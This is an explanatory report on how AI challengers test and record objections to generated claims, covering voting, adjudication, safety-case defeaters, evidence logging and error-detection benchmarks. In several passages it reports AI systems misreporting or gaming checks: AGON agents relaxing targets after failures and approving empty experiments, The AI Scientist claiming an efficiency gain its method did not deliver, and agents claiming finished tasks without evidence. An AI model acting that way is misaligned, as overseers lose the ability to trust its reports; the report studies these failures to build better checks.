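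Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the idea with 32 people and 64 exam questions in each of five subjects. In mathematics, people who answered the questions themselves got 66% right, those who compared two other people's answers got 82.5%, and those who also saw two critiques of the answers got 91%. Each task took about 15 minutes.

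However, people at the later stages could draw on more work by others. A majority vote among five separate answers reached 82%, and a vote among critiques with the same total effort reached 87%. The remaining advantage of criticising the critiques was 4 percentage points, or two to three questions. It was under 3 points in the other four subjects, and zero in one of them. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining more people's work, so the experiment gives only modest support to the idea that each further level is easier.

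The AI models in the study were less capable critics. When Qwen2.5 14B, a small, older model, compared a right answer with a wrong one, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it corrected them only 1.1% of the time. Adding more levels would help a model like this very little if the first answers shared a mistake.

Adding more levels also brings diminishing returns. Suppose a challenger files 100 objections, of which 60 are correct, and a meta-verifier rejects 90% of the false ones and 10% of the correct ones. That leaves 54 correct objections and 4 false ones, so precision rises from 60% to 93%. A third checker with the same error rates would reject about five more correct objections to remove fewer than four false ones. If it were the same model as the meta-verifier, it would probably do worse, because that model has already wrongly accepted the remaining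 false objections.

In practice, the final check on an objection relies on evidence from outside the model. McAleese and colleagues knew where the inserted bugs were, Shao and colleagues trained the first meta-verifier on experts' grades, and Agarwal required a test before anyone reported a security flaw. Known bugs, expert grades and tests can each show that a checker is wrong even when every model agrees with it.

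## When is a claim withdrawn, weakened or kept?

After an objection passes inspection, the system must decide what to do with the claim. The table shows five outcomes for the image-library report, each based on slightly different facts.

| Outcome | What the challenge established | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | The claim is false. | The loading routine rejects every oversized image. |
| Narrowed | The claim holds in fewer cases than stated. | The overflow occurs only in builds with the old compatibility option. |
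| Lowered in severity | The claim is true but matters less. | The overflow can crash the program but can't give an attacker control of it. |
| Marked unverified | Neither side has shown enough. | Nobody has managed to build the affected version and run the test. |
| Kept | The objection fails. | Another function calls the copying code directly, so the length check doesn't help. |

An objection can also be true but irrelevant. *Colombo* (2026) describes an automated research system in which a verifier checks refutations as well as proofs, and a counterexample must satisfy the claim's assumptions and contradict its conclusion. For instance, 11 is not the sum of two primes, but this doesn't refute the claim that every even number above 2 is such a sum, because 11 is odd.

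### Narrowing a claim

*Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) gives examples from economic theory. The task was to design incentives that discourage students from choosing easy courses and instructors from inflating grades, starting from a published method that adjusts grades for course difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results and OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. Koren checked each objection by hand, because Codex also flagged standard conventions as errors. Codex overturned three claims, with a different outcome each time.

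Claude claimed that a student could never gain by picking an easier course if the adjustment estimated a course's difficulty without using that student's own grades. Codex found a small counterexample. If another student has a lucky day in one course, the course looks easier than it is. The adjustment then gives too little credit to anyone else who took it, and they would have done better in a different course. Good and bad luck cancel out over many cases, so Koren kept the claim but narrowed it from "in every case" to "on average".

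Another claim was that payments to instructors would sum to zero, so the scheme would need no subsidy. Codex proved this impossible. Each payment combines a formula that depends on everyone's grades with an adjustment that may depend only on the other instructors' grades. The payments could always sum to zero only if the formulas' total could be written as a sum of terms that each leave out one instructor's grades, and it can't. Koren withdrew the claim. An alternative scheme balances the budget on average, but it no longer guarantees that honest grading is each instructor's best choice whatever the others do.

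Claude had also claimed that leaving out the student's own grades was necessary for fairness on average. Codex showed that the ordinary method was already fair on average, and a simulation gave the same result. The method that leaves out the student's own grades stayed in the paper, but for a different reason: it prevents students from influencing their own adjustment.

These examples come from one problem and one operator, and Koren warns that the paper's mathematics remains unverified. They show what can happen to a claim but not how often it happens. A challenger that could only accept or reject claims would have rejected a useful result about averages along with the false claim about every case.

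A generator could abuse narrowing by weakening a claim until it has almost no content. *CMASS* (2026), which describes a set of test questions for search agents, limits this by allowing a question only one more repair after a verifier confirms a refutation of its answer. A second confirmed refutation excludes the question.

### Labels for novelty, proof and severity

Labels let a system lower a claim's status without rewriting the claim. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper on machine-learning theory. One of its agents assumes that the central claim is already known and searches the literature for proof of this. It then labels the claim "open", "partial", "known" or "equivalent known". The last label presumably covers a result already published in another form, such as a theorem about networks that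 restates an older one about matrices.

If a claim is labelled "known" or "equivalent known", the system must either reformulate the contribution or give explicit evidence that the earlier result doesn't cover it. "Open" is a much weaker finding, because it only means that a search found nothing. Abdelmoneum and colleagues leave the final judgement of novelty to people and do not measure how often the labels are right.

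Different parts of one result may need different labels. In another of Koren's runs, a reviewing agent could approve a result, approve it with flags or reject it. The agent rejected a scheme for rewarding honest grading because an instructor who always reported the expected grade would score better (−1.130) than an honest one (−1.348). One correct proposition was kept, while the theorems about honesty became open conjectures.

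Withdrawing a claim can also affect other claims that depend on it. *Viva La Vida* (2026), which examines failures in a system of proof-writing agents, suggests marking results as provisional if they came from an attempt that reviewers later rejected. The system already stored the links between attempts and results but never used them. "Provisional" is a better label than "false", since a theorem can be true even if one proof of it fails.

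A claim about a security flaw is usually weakened by lowering its severity score on the standard scale from 0 to 10. In Agarwal's campaigns, opposing agents lowered 8 of the 9 scores measured. The agents that found the flaws may have exaggerated them, or the opposing agents may have been under pressure to find something to reduce. Nine cases with no agreed correct score aren't enough to tell which.

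### How much an objection should lower confidence

The right response to an objection depends on how often the challenger objects to true and false claims. Suppose that 70% of a generator's claims are true, and that the challenger objects to 80% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones. Out of 100 claims, it objects to 24 of the 30 false ones and 14 of the 70 true ones. Only 14 of the 38 claims that draw an objection are true, so an objection lowers confidence in a claim from 70% to about 37%. Of the 62 claims that draw no objection, 56 are true, so confidence in those rises to about 90%.

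The same calculation is easier to repeat with odds, meaning the ratio of true claims to false ones:

new odds = old odds × P(objection if true) / P(objection if false)

The starting odds are 7:3. The objection multiplies them by 20/80, or one quarter, which gives 7:12. If a second, independent challenger with the same error rates also objects, the odds fall to 7:48 and confidence falls to about 13%. If it finds nothing wrong, the odds return to 7:3 and confidence to 70%.

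A copy of the first objection doesn't change confidence in the claim, because the copy would have appeared whether the claim was true or false. Real challengers often nearly copy each other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes in uniform juries of Qwen3 models. If the second challenger repeats the first one's verdict 95% of the time and otherwise judges independently, its objection lowers confidence only from 36.8% to 36.1%.

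Better evidence has a much larger effect. Suppose the challenger runs a test instead of giving an opinion, and 80% of false claims fail the test but only 1% of true claims do. A single failure lowers confidence in the claim from 70% to about 3%, compared with 13% after two independent opinions.

Whether to withdraw the claim also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If publishing a false claim is four times as bad as withholding a true one, the system should publish only claims that are at least 80% likely to be true. A claim at 70% falls short even before anyone objects, but surviving the challenger makes it likely enough to publish. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

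### Objections, votes and adjudicators

Few systems calculate these odds. Most use a simple rule, the strictest being that one well-grounded objection is enough to reject a claim. Agarwal applies this rule to security flaws, and *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) applies it to mathematical proofs. In *Stellar Colosseum*, several reviewers read the whole proof, and the system merges duplicate criticisms but keeps distinct ones. It then rejects the proof if there is one concrete fatal defect, however many reviewers approved it. This makes sense because a false step is still false when other reviewers overlook it.

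Abdelmoneum and colleagues use a similar rule for draft papers. Their reviewing agent looks for five serious defects, including missing experimental results and formal claims with no proof sketch. Any one of them caps the paper's score at 4, however well the paper is written. A score of 8 or more means the paper is nearly ready to publish.

Majority voting is more useful for choosing between candidates. *Stellar Colosseum* also reports a test in which two Gemini models each wrote one proof for each of 300 problems in theoretical computer science. The system submitted the first model's proof if at least five of eight critiques judged it correct, and otherwise submitted the second model's. This method solved 71% of the problems, compared with 55% for the better model alone. A vote can also even out differences in strictness between judges. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges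 from different developers passed 41.7%, 53.6% and 63.5% of the same items.

A vote works badly when most judges share the same bias. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

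The researchers call this agreeableness bias. It is easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at rejecting invalid feedback, but it rejected only 53.5% of it and accepted the smallest share of valid feedback of any model, 83.8%.

A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, in which any four judges can reject an item. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

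Of 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 75 would be invalid. The majority vote would catch 14 of these and the veto would catch 23, but the veto would also reject about 42 valid pieces, so nearly two-thirds of its rejections would be mistaken.

Letting a single judge veto an item would catch more errors, but it would still miss the 26% of invalid feedback that every judge missed. It could also reject up to 42% of the valid feedback, because the 14 judges unanimously approved only 58% of it. Some of that 42% may be due to missing verdicts. Even so, given these figures, a single-judge veto is sensible only if the objection includes evidence that someone can check.

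The threshold of four also came from the human labels in this dataset, and other judges would need a different one. The models are now old, and some newer ones err in the other direction, as GPT-5.5 did when it rejected valid proofs for being too informal. Jain and colleagues got better results from a statistical correction for each judge's bias. With enough labelled data, the correction estimated a generator's share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. But it can't identify which items are wrong, because it estimates only the overall share.

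An adjudicator can examine the evidence behind each objection instead of counting votes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *VeriHarness* why this may work better. They had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt had the right answer 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

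In their system, one agent settles disagreements by checking the source files, while another attacks the points that every attempt agrees on. An adjudicator in a fresh context then upholds each finding, overturns it or leaves it unresolved. In the researchers' example, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars, from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million dollars, from the final report. The file history shows that the final report replaced the draft, so the minority answer wins. The files also show that the currency is euros. All three attempts got this wrong, so a vote could not have corrected it.

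If the evidence doesn't settle a point, the finished document gives both readings where its format allows. On five sets of office tasks, the full system scored about 6 points higher on average than a single attempt. When it only chose the best attempt, it beat majority voting on every set with both models tested. A simpler checker with the same access to the files, but without the separate roles and written checking procedures, improved the choice about half as much, so access to evidence and guidance on what to look for both help.

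### A real flaw that every agent rejected

Any of these rules can reject a true claim. Agarwal's agents rejected one about a flaw in Little CMS, a library that manages colour in images. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-41254 Detail* (2026), the function CubeSize checks for an integer overflow only after multiplying. An integer overflow occurs when a result is too large for the space reserved for it and wraps round to a smaller number. That smaller number may then pass the check.

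The agents voted unanimously not to report the flaw. They had calculated that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to trigger it, and saw no plausible way to deliver one. Another agent, whose role was to look for ways to make the attack work, then searched possible dimensions for the colour table and found a trigger of 4.8 kilobytes.

The flaw received a CVE identifier, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41254 Little CMS* (2026) lists fixes in July and August 2026 for several versions of its operating system and of the Java development kit. OSV's *CVE-2026-41254* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 4.0, based on a difficult attack by someone with local access. In a comment on Red Hat's page, Agarwal notes that the US vulnerability database had rescored it at 7.5, based on an easy attack over a network. Challenges to severity therefore need to be able to raise a score as well as lower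 it.

The agents' objection showed only that nobody had found a practical way to exploit the flaw, not that the flaw was absent. This would have justified a low severity score or the label "unverified", but not dropping the claim. The unanimous vote added little evidence, because the objection rested on one estimate of the smallest possible trigger.

### Appeals and rescue

Agarwal's procedure has several stages for removing false claims but relies on a person to restore true ones that it rejects. He proposes, but has not tested, adding an agent to do this. After a unanimous rejection, the agent would start in a fresh context with instructions to confirm the claim.

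Such an agent would need to meet a high standard of evidence, because most rejected claims are false. Among 100 claims that two independent objections have reduced to a 13% chance of being true, about 13 would be true. An agent that made a convincing case for 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones would revive about 8 true claims and 17 false ones. If it also had to produce a working test, such as the 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and only 1% of the false claims could pass, it would revive the same 8 true claims and about one false one.

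An appeal gives the generator's side a chance to answer an objection before the verdict. *DIAGPaper* (2026) describes a system that reviews scientific papers. An agent playing the author contests each criticism separately, for at most three rounds. The exchange can end when the author agent gives evidence from the paper that the reviewer cannot counter, or when both agree that the criticism is partly valid.

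This kind of appeal can correct a reviewer who has misread the paper, but it probably wouldn't have saved the Little CMS finding. The objection was reasonable given the only known trigger, and a better argument wouldn't have produced a smaller trigger. Reopening a rejected claim is therefore most justified when someone has new evidence or a new place to search. To make this possible, *Stellar Colosseum* stores each failed approach with the exact point of failure and the conditions under which a variant might still work.

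## How are objections and verdicts recorded?

Agarwal's agents recorded a specific reason for rejecting the flaw in Little CMS, so another agent could test that reason and find it wrong. It could not have done so if they had recorded only the word "rejected".

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there repeat the challenge and judge the result. The table shows an example record for the image-library report, with invented details.

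| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Claim 17, version 1: "In release 2.4, an oversized image overflows a 256-byte block of memory and lets an attacker take over the program. Severity: critical." |
| Generator | Model A, session 52, 1 March |
| Objection | "The loading routine rejects data longer than 256 bytes, so the overflow is impossible." |
| Evidence | Lines 88–94 of load.c, and a script that feeds the library an oversized image |
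| How to rerun it | Build release 2.4 with the default options and run the script. The library should refuse the image. |
| What the challenger saw | The claim and the source code, but not the build files or the generator's conversation |
| Challenger's model and settings | Model B, with the exact version that the server reported; high reasoning effort; permission to run programs; full prompt and raw output saved |
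| Did the review finish? | Yes |
| Verdict | Objection upheld, 3 March |
| Decided by | The script's result, which a maintainer confirmed |
| New status | Withdrawn |
| Appeal | 5 March: the generator points out that a compatibility option turns off the length check. With that option on, the same script overwrites memory. The maintainer changes the verdict to "partly upheld". |
| Status after appeal | Claim 17, version 2: "Moderate flaw in builds with the compatibility option" |
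| Reopen if | Anyone changes load.c or the build options |

The claim needs a version number because its wording can change after an objection. The length check refutes version 1 but not version 2, which covers only builds that skip the check. Without the number, someone could later cite the old objection against a true claim.

The note on what the challenger saw helps explain its mistake. The challenger hadn't seen the build files, so a better model might have made the same mistake. The model and settings matter when a second challenger agrees, because two sessions of one model with the same prompt may give nearly the same answer for the same reasons.

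An appeal is recorded as a new entry, and the first verdict stays in place. This avoids the kind of loss that Sun and colleagues report in their research system, AGON, where a new version of a project's status file silently overwrote instructions from people.

The next challenger's prompt should also leave out the record, because earlier verdicts could influence the challenger. Agarwal's system stores each candidate's history on disk, which preserves it between sessions without showing it to the opposing agents.

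### Defeaters in safety cases

Safety engineers already record objections in a similar way. A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A defeater is a recorded doubt about that argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, with the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

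*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which can also be applied to the image-library report:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may be false, such as the length check.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the agent may have tested the wrong release.
- An undercutting defeater finds a gap in the reasoning. The overflow may be real, for instance, but only crash the program, so it doesn't follow that an attacker can take control.

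The generator can use the defeater's recorded type to identify what it has to repair. For example, new evidence can answer an undermining defeater, but it won't fix a gap in the reasoning.

Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by raising doubts about it and eliminating them one by one. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) recommends challenging safety cases because the people who judge them are prone to confirmation bias. Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing such cases. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), requires a finished case to record the defeaters (doubts) it has answered as well as the argument in its favour.

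Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this method to an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of helping cyberattackers. Once someone raises a defeater, the claim counts as unsupported until someone investigates it. The investigation can have three outcomes:

- Refuted: the doubt was mistaken. The claim regains its support, and the defeater can stay in the file as commentary.
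- Sustained: the doubt was right, so the developer has to change the system or the argument.
- Residual: the doubt remains, and the developer explicitly accepts it.

The case is incomplete until every defeater has one of these outcomes.

Residual doubts add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the argument with seven independent parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part. If a developer accepted a 2% doubt about each part, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 87%. Someone reading the doubts one at a time could easily accept each one and miss their combined effect on the conclusion.

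Gohar and colleagues used 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, then turned the criteria into a one-page card. The card has much the same fields as the table above, plus the doubt's severity, what triggers it, how to monitor it and what risk remains after a fix. They also recommend keeping dismissed defeaters with the reasons for dismissal, so that a reviewer can check those reasons and nobody has to repeat the work.

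One filled-in card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety case assumes that the sensors back each other up, but if they are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their errors. The card is marked "open" and records that some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

The example also shows that a record can differ from the claim it challenges. The paper's text gives the challenged claim as G1.2, that the drone reliably identifies all nearby hazards, but the card gives it as C3.2, that the drone reliably identifies and classifies them. A drone that detects an aircraft but mistakes it for a bird would satisfy the first version but not the second.

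Filling in cards can also create a false impression of rigour. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records minor doubts and leaves out serious ones. The number of resolved objections is therefore a poor measure of how hard anyone tried to refute a claim. The researchers have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers.

### Tying a claim to a logged run

A program can check some records. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) presents a system that blocks an agent's claim to have finished a task unless a log supports it. The log comes from MLflow, a tool that stores the settings, results and files of machine-learning experiments and gives each run an identifier.

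Before the work starts, an agent writes an evidence contract, which lists the run's identifier, the files it must produce, the measurements it must report and the final status "FINISHED". At the first gate, three agents check the contract. Each measurement must have a type and a range, and the contract cannot contain placeholders such as "TBD". All three agents must approve it with a confidence of at least 0.7.

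The second gate comes after the work, when a program looks up the run in MLflow and checks that it exists, that it finished and that the files are there. If the contract requires particular measurements, the program also checks that they fall within range. A claim that passes goes into a ledger. The sample entry for a training task gives the run's identifier, the model's error on validation data (1.234), the number of passes through the data (3), the names of three files and the time of the check.

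Chen tested three versions of the system on eight tasks. He reports that hallucinated claims fell from 100% with no gates to 25% with only the second gate and 0% with both, but these figures are much weaker evidence than they appear.

The 100% figure comes from a system that didn't have to log its work. Chen counted a claim as hallucinated if the agent reported success and the logged evidence was missing, so a task the agent completed but didn't log would also count. The result shows that agents often don't keep records unless they are forced to, but it doesn't show that all eight claims were false.

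The 25% refers to two tasks that the second gate stopped. In one, the agent had logged only five of the eight promised measurements, and in the other it had given a placeholder instead of a run identifier. Neither claim would have reached the final report, but the first gate caught such problems earlier, before the agent spent time on the work. It also blocked a chart-export task that passed when only the second gate was in use.

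Each version attempted each task once, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Chen argues that one attempt is enough because looking up a run always gives the same answer. That is true, but an agent may log its work on one attempt and fail to log it on the next. The paper also gives two totals, five and six, for the tasks that passed with only the second gate.

Another weakness of EviBound is that it revises the contract when a measurement falls outside the agreed range. This is reasonable if the range was unrealistic, but agents could also lower the target until the result passes. Sun and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in AGON, where a tracking error of five metres became acceptable after an algorithm kept failing. The ledger should therefore keep the original contract next to the revised one.

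Checking that a file exists also doesn't show what it contains. In one AGON project, an auditing agent approved an experiment after counting its directories, although none of the data files contained measurements. A program that checked only whether the files existed would have made the same mistake. When the researchers later gave a single model a snapshot of the project, it noticed the problem immediately. AGON wrote this account itself, as a demonstration for the paper, so the details should be treated with some caution.

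### Noticing when a verdict is out of date

A verdict that was correct when recorded can later become wrong. For example, if a programmer removes the length check from the image library, the objection that refuted the original claim no longer holds.

*'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (nikomatsakis, 2026) describes a way to catch such changes. When an agent makes a judgement that no program can fully check, it writes an evidence file containing its reasoning and the inputs it relied on, such as a function or a test. Whenever someone changes the code, the project's build system automatically checks that the file exists and that the current inputs match the recorded ones. If an input has changed, the check fails and an agent has to reconsider the judgement.

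The build system can't check the reasoning, because it is in ordinary language. But other agents can review it later, even if nothing has changed, and may notice something the first one missed. nikomatsakis calls this a correctness ratchet, because the program should come closer to its requirements over time. A later agent could also replace a good judgement with a bad one, so the old file is worth keeping.

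His tool Habeas Codicem applies the idea to written requirements. The project fails its tests until an agent has explained how the code meets each requirement. The agent has to include among its inputs any function labelled as linked to a requirement, which makes it harder to leave out inconvenient code. It can still omit unlabelled inputs. In the image-library example, an evidence file that listed load.c but not the build files would remain valid after someone made the compatibility option the default. nikomatsakis gives examples of the technique but doesn't measure how many errors it catches.

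### Links from claims to evidence

A long research report may contain dozens of claims, and a log of everything the agent did may not show which evidence supports which claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system, reported that it had made training more efficient, although its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The logs recorded what had run but not why the system called the result an improvement, and independent evaluators spent hours working out what had happened.

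Rasheed and colleagues propose storing a report as a graph that links sources, steps of reasoning and claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", so an objection can become part of the graph. They define four measures of how easy such a report is to audit:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
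- Contradiction transparency is the share of the actual contradictions between sources that the report mentions.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim, given the graph and the sources.

In the researchers' example, a report draws three claims from four sources. Only one claim is traceable, so coverage is 0.33. One of the four citations supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. The report mentions neither of two contradictions, so transparency is 0. A version with explicit reasoning scores 1 on all three measures. The researchers made up this example to explain the measures and have not shown that real systems can reach such scores.

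Coverage and soundness need to be measured together, because an agent could reach full coverage by attaching a vaguely related paper to every claim. Measuring soundness requires judging whether each source supports its claim, and a model that does this can make the same mistakes as any other challenger.

Contradiction transparency is the hardest to measure because it requires a complete list of the contradictions, and missing some can inflate the score. If a report mentions four of ten contradictions, its score should be 0.4. But if the evaluator finds only five, including those four, the score rises to 0.8.

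The system in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) keeps provenance records that let an auditor look up which model version drafted a passage of an argument, which evidence supports it and which person approved or changed it.

When a claim concerns an agent's conduct, the evidence is often a single moment in a long conversation. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a system that puts agents under pressure in multi-turn conversations, then has several model "jurors" judge the transcript from different perspectives. Each judgement links to the turns it is based on. For example, if an agent claims in turn 9 to have cancelled an order, a juror can cite that turn and point out that the agent never used the cancellation tool. Much of the system is closer to red teaming than to testing claims, but this way of recording verdicts suits both.

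The system holds another vote when the jurors disagree. The record should include the first votes too, because a unanimous second vote may only mean that some jurors gave in to the others.

### Rules with the incidents behind them

Records can also improve later challenges. Agarwal recorded each of the 56 rules from the OpenSSL work with the failure or near miss that prompted it. Some rules are advice, and others are simple checks that the agents followed the procedure.

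Knowing the incident behind a rule helps people decide whether the rule applies to a new case. For example, the rule that a test must come before any report goes back to the OpenSSL flaw that didn't exist. From that incident, people can see that the test is meant to supply evidence from outside the agents' shared reasoning, so they can compare compilers instead when the claim concerns a written standard.

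There is little evidence that the rules help. Agarwal's impression is that the roughly 30 rules that carried over to wolfSSL improved precision there before the campaign's first failure, but nobody compared results with and without the rules.

Agarwal has published the rules but is withholding the logs for individual candidates because they describe vulnerabilities that maintainers may not have fixed yet. An edited selection is due once the embargoes end. Until then, outsiders can't check whether the roughly 135 rejections were justified. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each log now would at least let later readers confirm that nobody had altered it since.

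### An audit of 900 review records

Song shows how much can go wrong with records even in a controlled experiment. He compared reviewers from the same and different models, and audited the records of all 900 review sessions before analysing the results.

The records of the 540 reviews by other developers' models included the requested model, the duration and the time. The other 360 reviews used the model that had written the work, through the coding agent Claude Code. The session managing these reviews copied their findings into files without keeping the raw output, and in several runs all 30 files had the same timestamp. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song couldn't confirm that these were a reviewer's unedited findings, so he excluded the run.

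That run had the lowest score of the three in which the model reviewed its work in the same conversation. Excluding it reduces the advantage of reviewing in a fresh context from 4.1 points to 1.5 on F1, the measure that combines precision and recall. An advantage of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

Song also found 14 failed sessions that had gone into the data as reviews with no findings. Five had timed out or crashed, and nine had produced output that the program couldn't read. Eight of the 14 came from one of the ten groups, whose F1 rose from 24.6% to 27.0% when he left out the failures.

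The same mistake would matter more in a working system, because a claim could seem to have survived a challenge that never took place. In the earlier example, where 70% of the generator's claims are true, a claim that draws no objection has about a 90% chance of being true. If the challenger crashed, the chance is still 70%. A record therefore needs separate entries for "no objection" and "review did not finish".

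The audit couldn't recover some information because nobody had saved it. Song has the prompts specified for the 360 same-model reviews but not the ones the reviewers received. For the other reviews, he knows which model he requested but not which version the server used. One reviewer, GPT-5.4, could open files in its working folder, and there is no record of which folder that was. If the folder contained the list of planted errors, GPT-5.4 could have read the answers. None of its findings mentions the list, but Song accepts that this doesn't rule out its having read them.

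Claude Code, which ran the doubtful reviews, also wrote the scripts used to audit them. Song describes the remaining same-model records as unverified.

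## How many errors do challengers catch, and how many false alarms do they raise?

Measuring a challenger's recall requires knowing which errors it missed, and a record of its objections doesn't show those. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) addresses this problem in databases of values taken from scientific papers. Nobody had labelled the values as right or wrong, so the researchers generated an artificial literature in which they knew every error. A check that compared different reports on the same material caught 58% of the errors with a precision of 98%. Adding checks against physics and a review by a model raised recall to 81% but lowered precision to 85%.

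Other researchers plant errors in real papers or use material that people have already labelled. An easier method is to run the challenger on ordinary work and check each objection afterwards, but this measures only precision, not recall.

### CRED, a benchmark for economics papers

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI models find errors in public policy research. Their project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or subsidy. Having experts review them all would have cost too much, so the researchers needed an automated challenger, which they call a verifier, and a way to test whether it worked.

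They began with a list of the ways such a paper can be wrong, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). They give the example of an imaginary paper that reports downloading data from the US Census Bureau, running a particular type of regression and finding an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is either true or false. For example, the data could have come from somewhere else, or the program could have run a different regression.

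CRED has version numbers because its authors expect to revise it, and they do not claim that the current version, 0.92, covers every checkable error. A verifier's score on the benchmark is therefore its recall only for the errors that CRED describes.

The main test uses papers with one known error each and covers 80 combinations of models and settings. About eighteen months before the study, the first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models caught about 83%. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to catch 99%.

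Checking also became much cheaper. The lowest price of a check that catches 50% of errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price of one that catches 20% fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Such checks are mediocre, but a team can combine several, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that combinations built largely from open-weight models were very cost-effective.

The 99% figure doesn't measure false objections. In a separate study of precision, an expert judged whether a verifier's objections were valid, but that study used Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when the researchers chose it. Codex 5.5's precision therefore can't be paired with the newer model's recall. The newer model may be better at recognising errors, or it may object more readily, as GPT-4o did when Jin and Chen asked it to explain and fix faulty code.

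Recall also falls when a paper contains more than one error, possibly because a model that has found a serious problem searches less thoroughly for another. The researchers tested 18 configurations on papers with two errors, but these did not include every new model, so the size of the drop for the best verifier is uncertain.

The verifiers' stated confidence was also too poorly calibrated to show when a person could safely skip checking a paper. If it were well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 papers that a verifier called clean with 95% confidence would be clean.

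### Why 99% on planted errors is not 99% on natural ones

A planted error can be easier to find than one an author makes. Suppose someone changes "15 percentage points" to "51" in a paper's text but not in its table. A challenger can catch this by comparing the two. An author who misunderstands what a survey question measured will probably repeat the misunderstanding in the text, the table and the program, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

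How many errors a challenger catches also depends on the types of error in the test. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools on 100 errors planted in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. An omission leaves no false sentence to question, so the challenger has to identify what the paper should have contained.

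Litvak did not measure false objections. Pooling the systems' findings also pools their mistakes, so the 93 catches could have come with many false objections.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) varied the severity of errors planted in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, so a system's score depends heavily on how subtle the planted errors are. The reviewing system Skepthical and two reviewers with structured procedures, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. Two open-weight models trained to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of all the errors, even in that field.

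A challenger with high recall for individual errors can still miss one in a paper that has several. If a paper has five errors and the challenger has a 99% chance of finding each, independently of the others, it finds all five 95% of the time. If the chance is 80%, it finds all five only 33% of the time.

An experiment with authors' own mistakes gave much less encouraging results than CRED. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error he had helped identify or correct. For three of them, *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes how he first asked each model whether the key result was mathematically correct, then challenged its answer as needed. One of these three papers used inconsistent definitions of a price bubble, and the other two contained incorrect proofs.

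In a test of how well AI models find errors in economics papers, no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes constructed counterexamples or corrected proofs. Corrections to the papers were already in print, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would have made the test easier than a search for unknown errors.

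Four papers are too few to estimate recall, and the models tested included ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 but not the one that later scored 99% on CRED. Economic theory also differs from the data analysis in policy papers. The experiment doesn't contradict the 99%, but it is a good reason not to assume the figure applies elsewhere.

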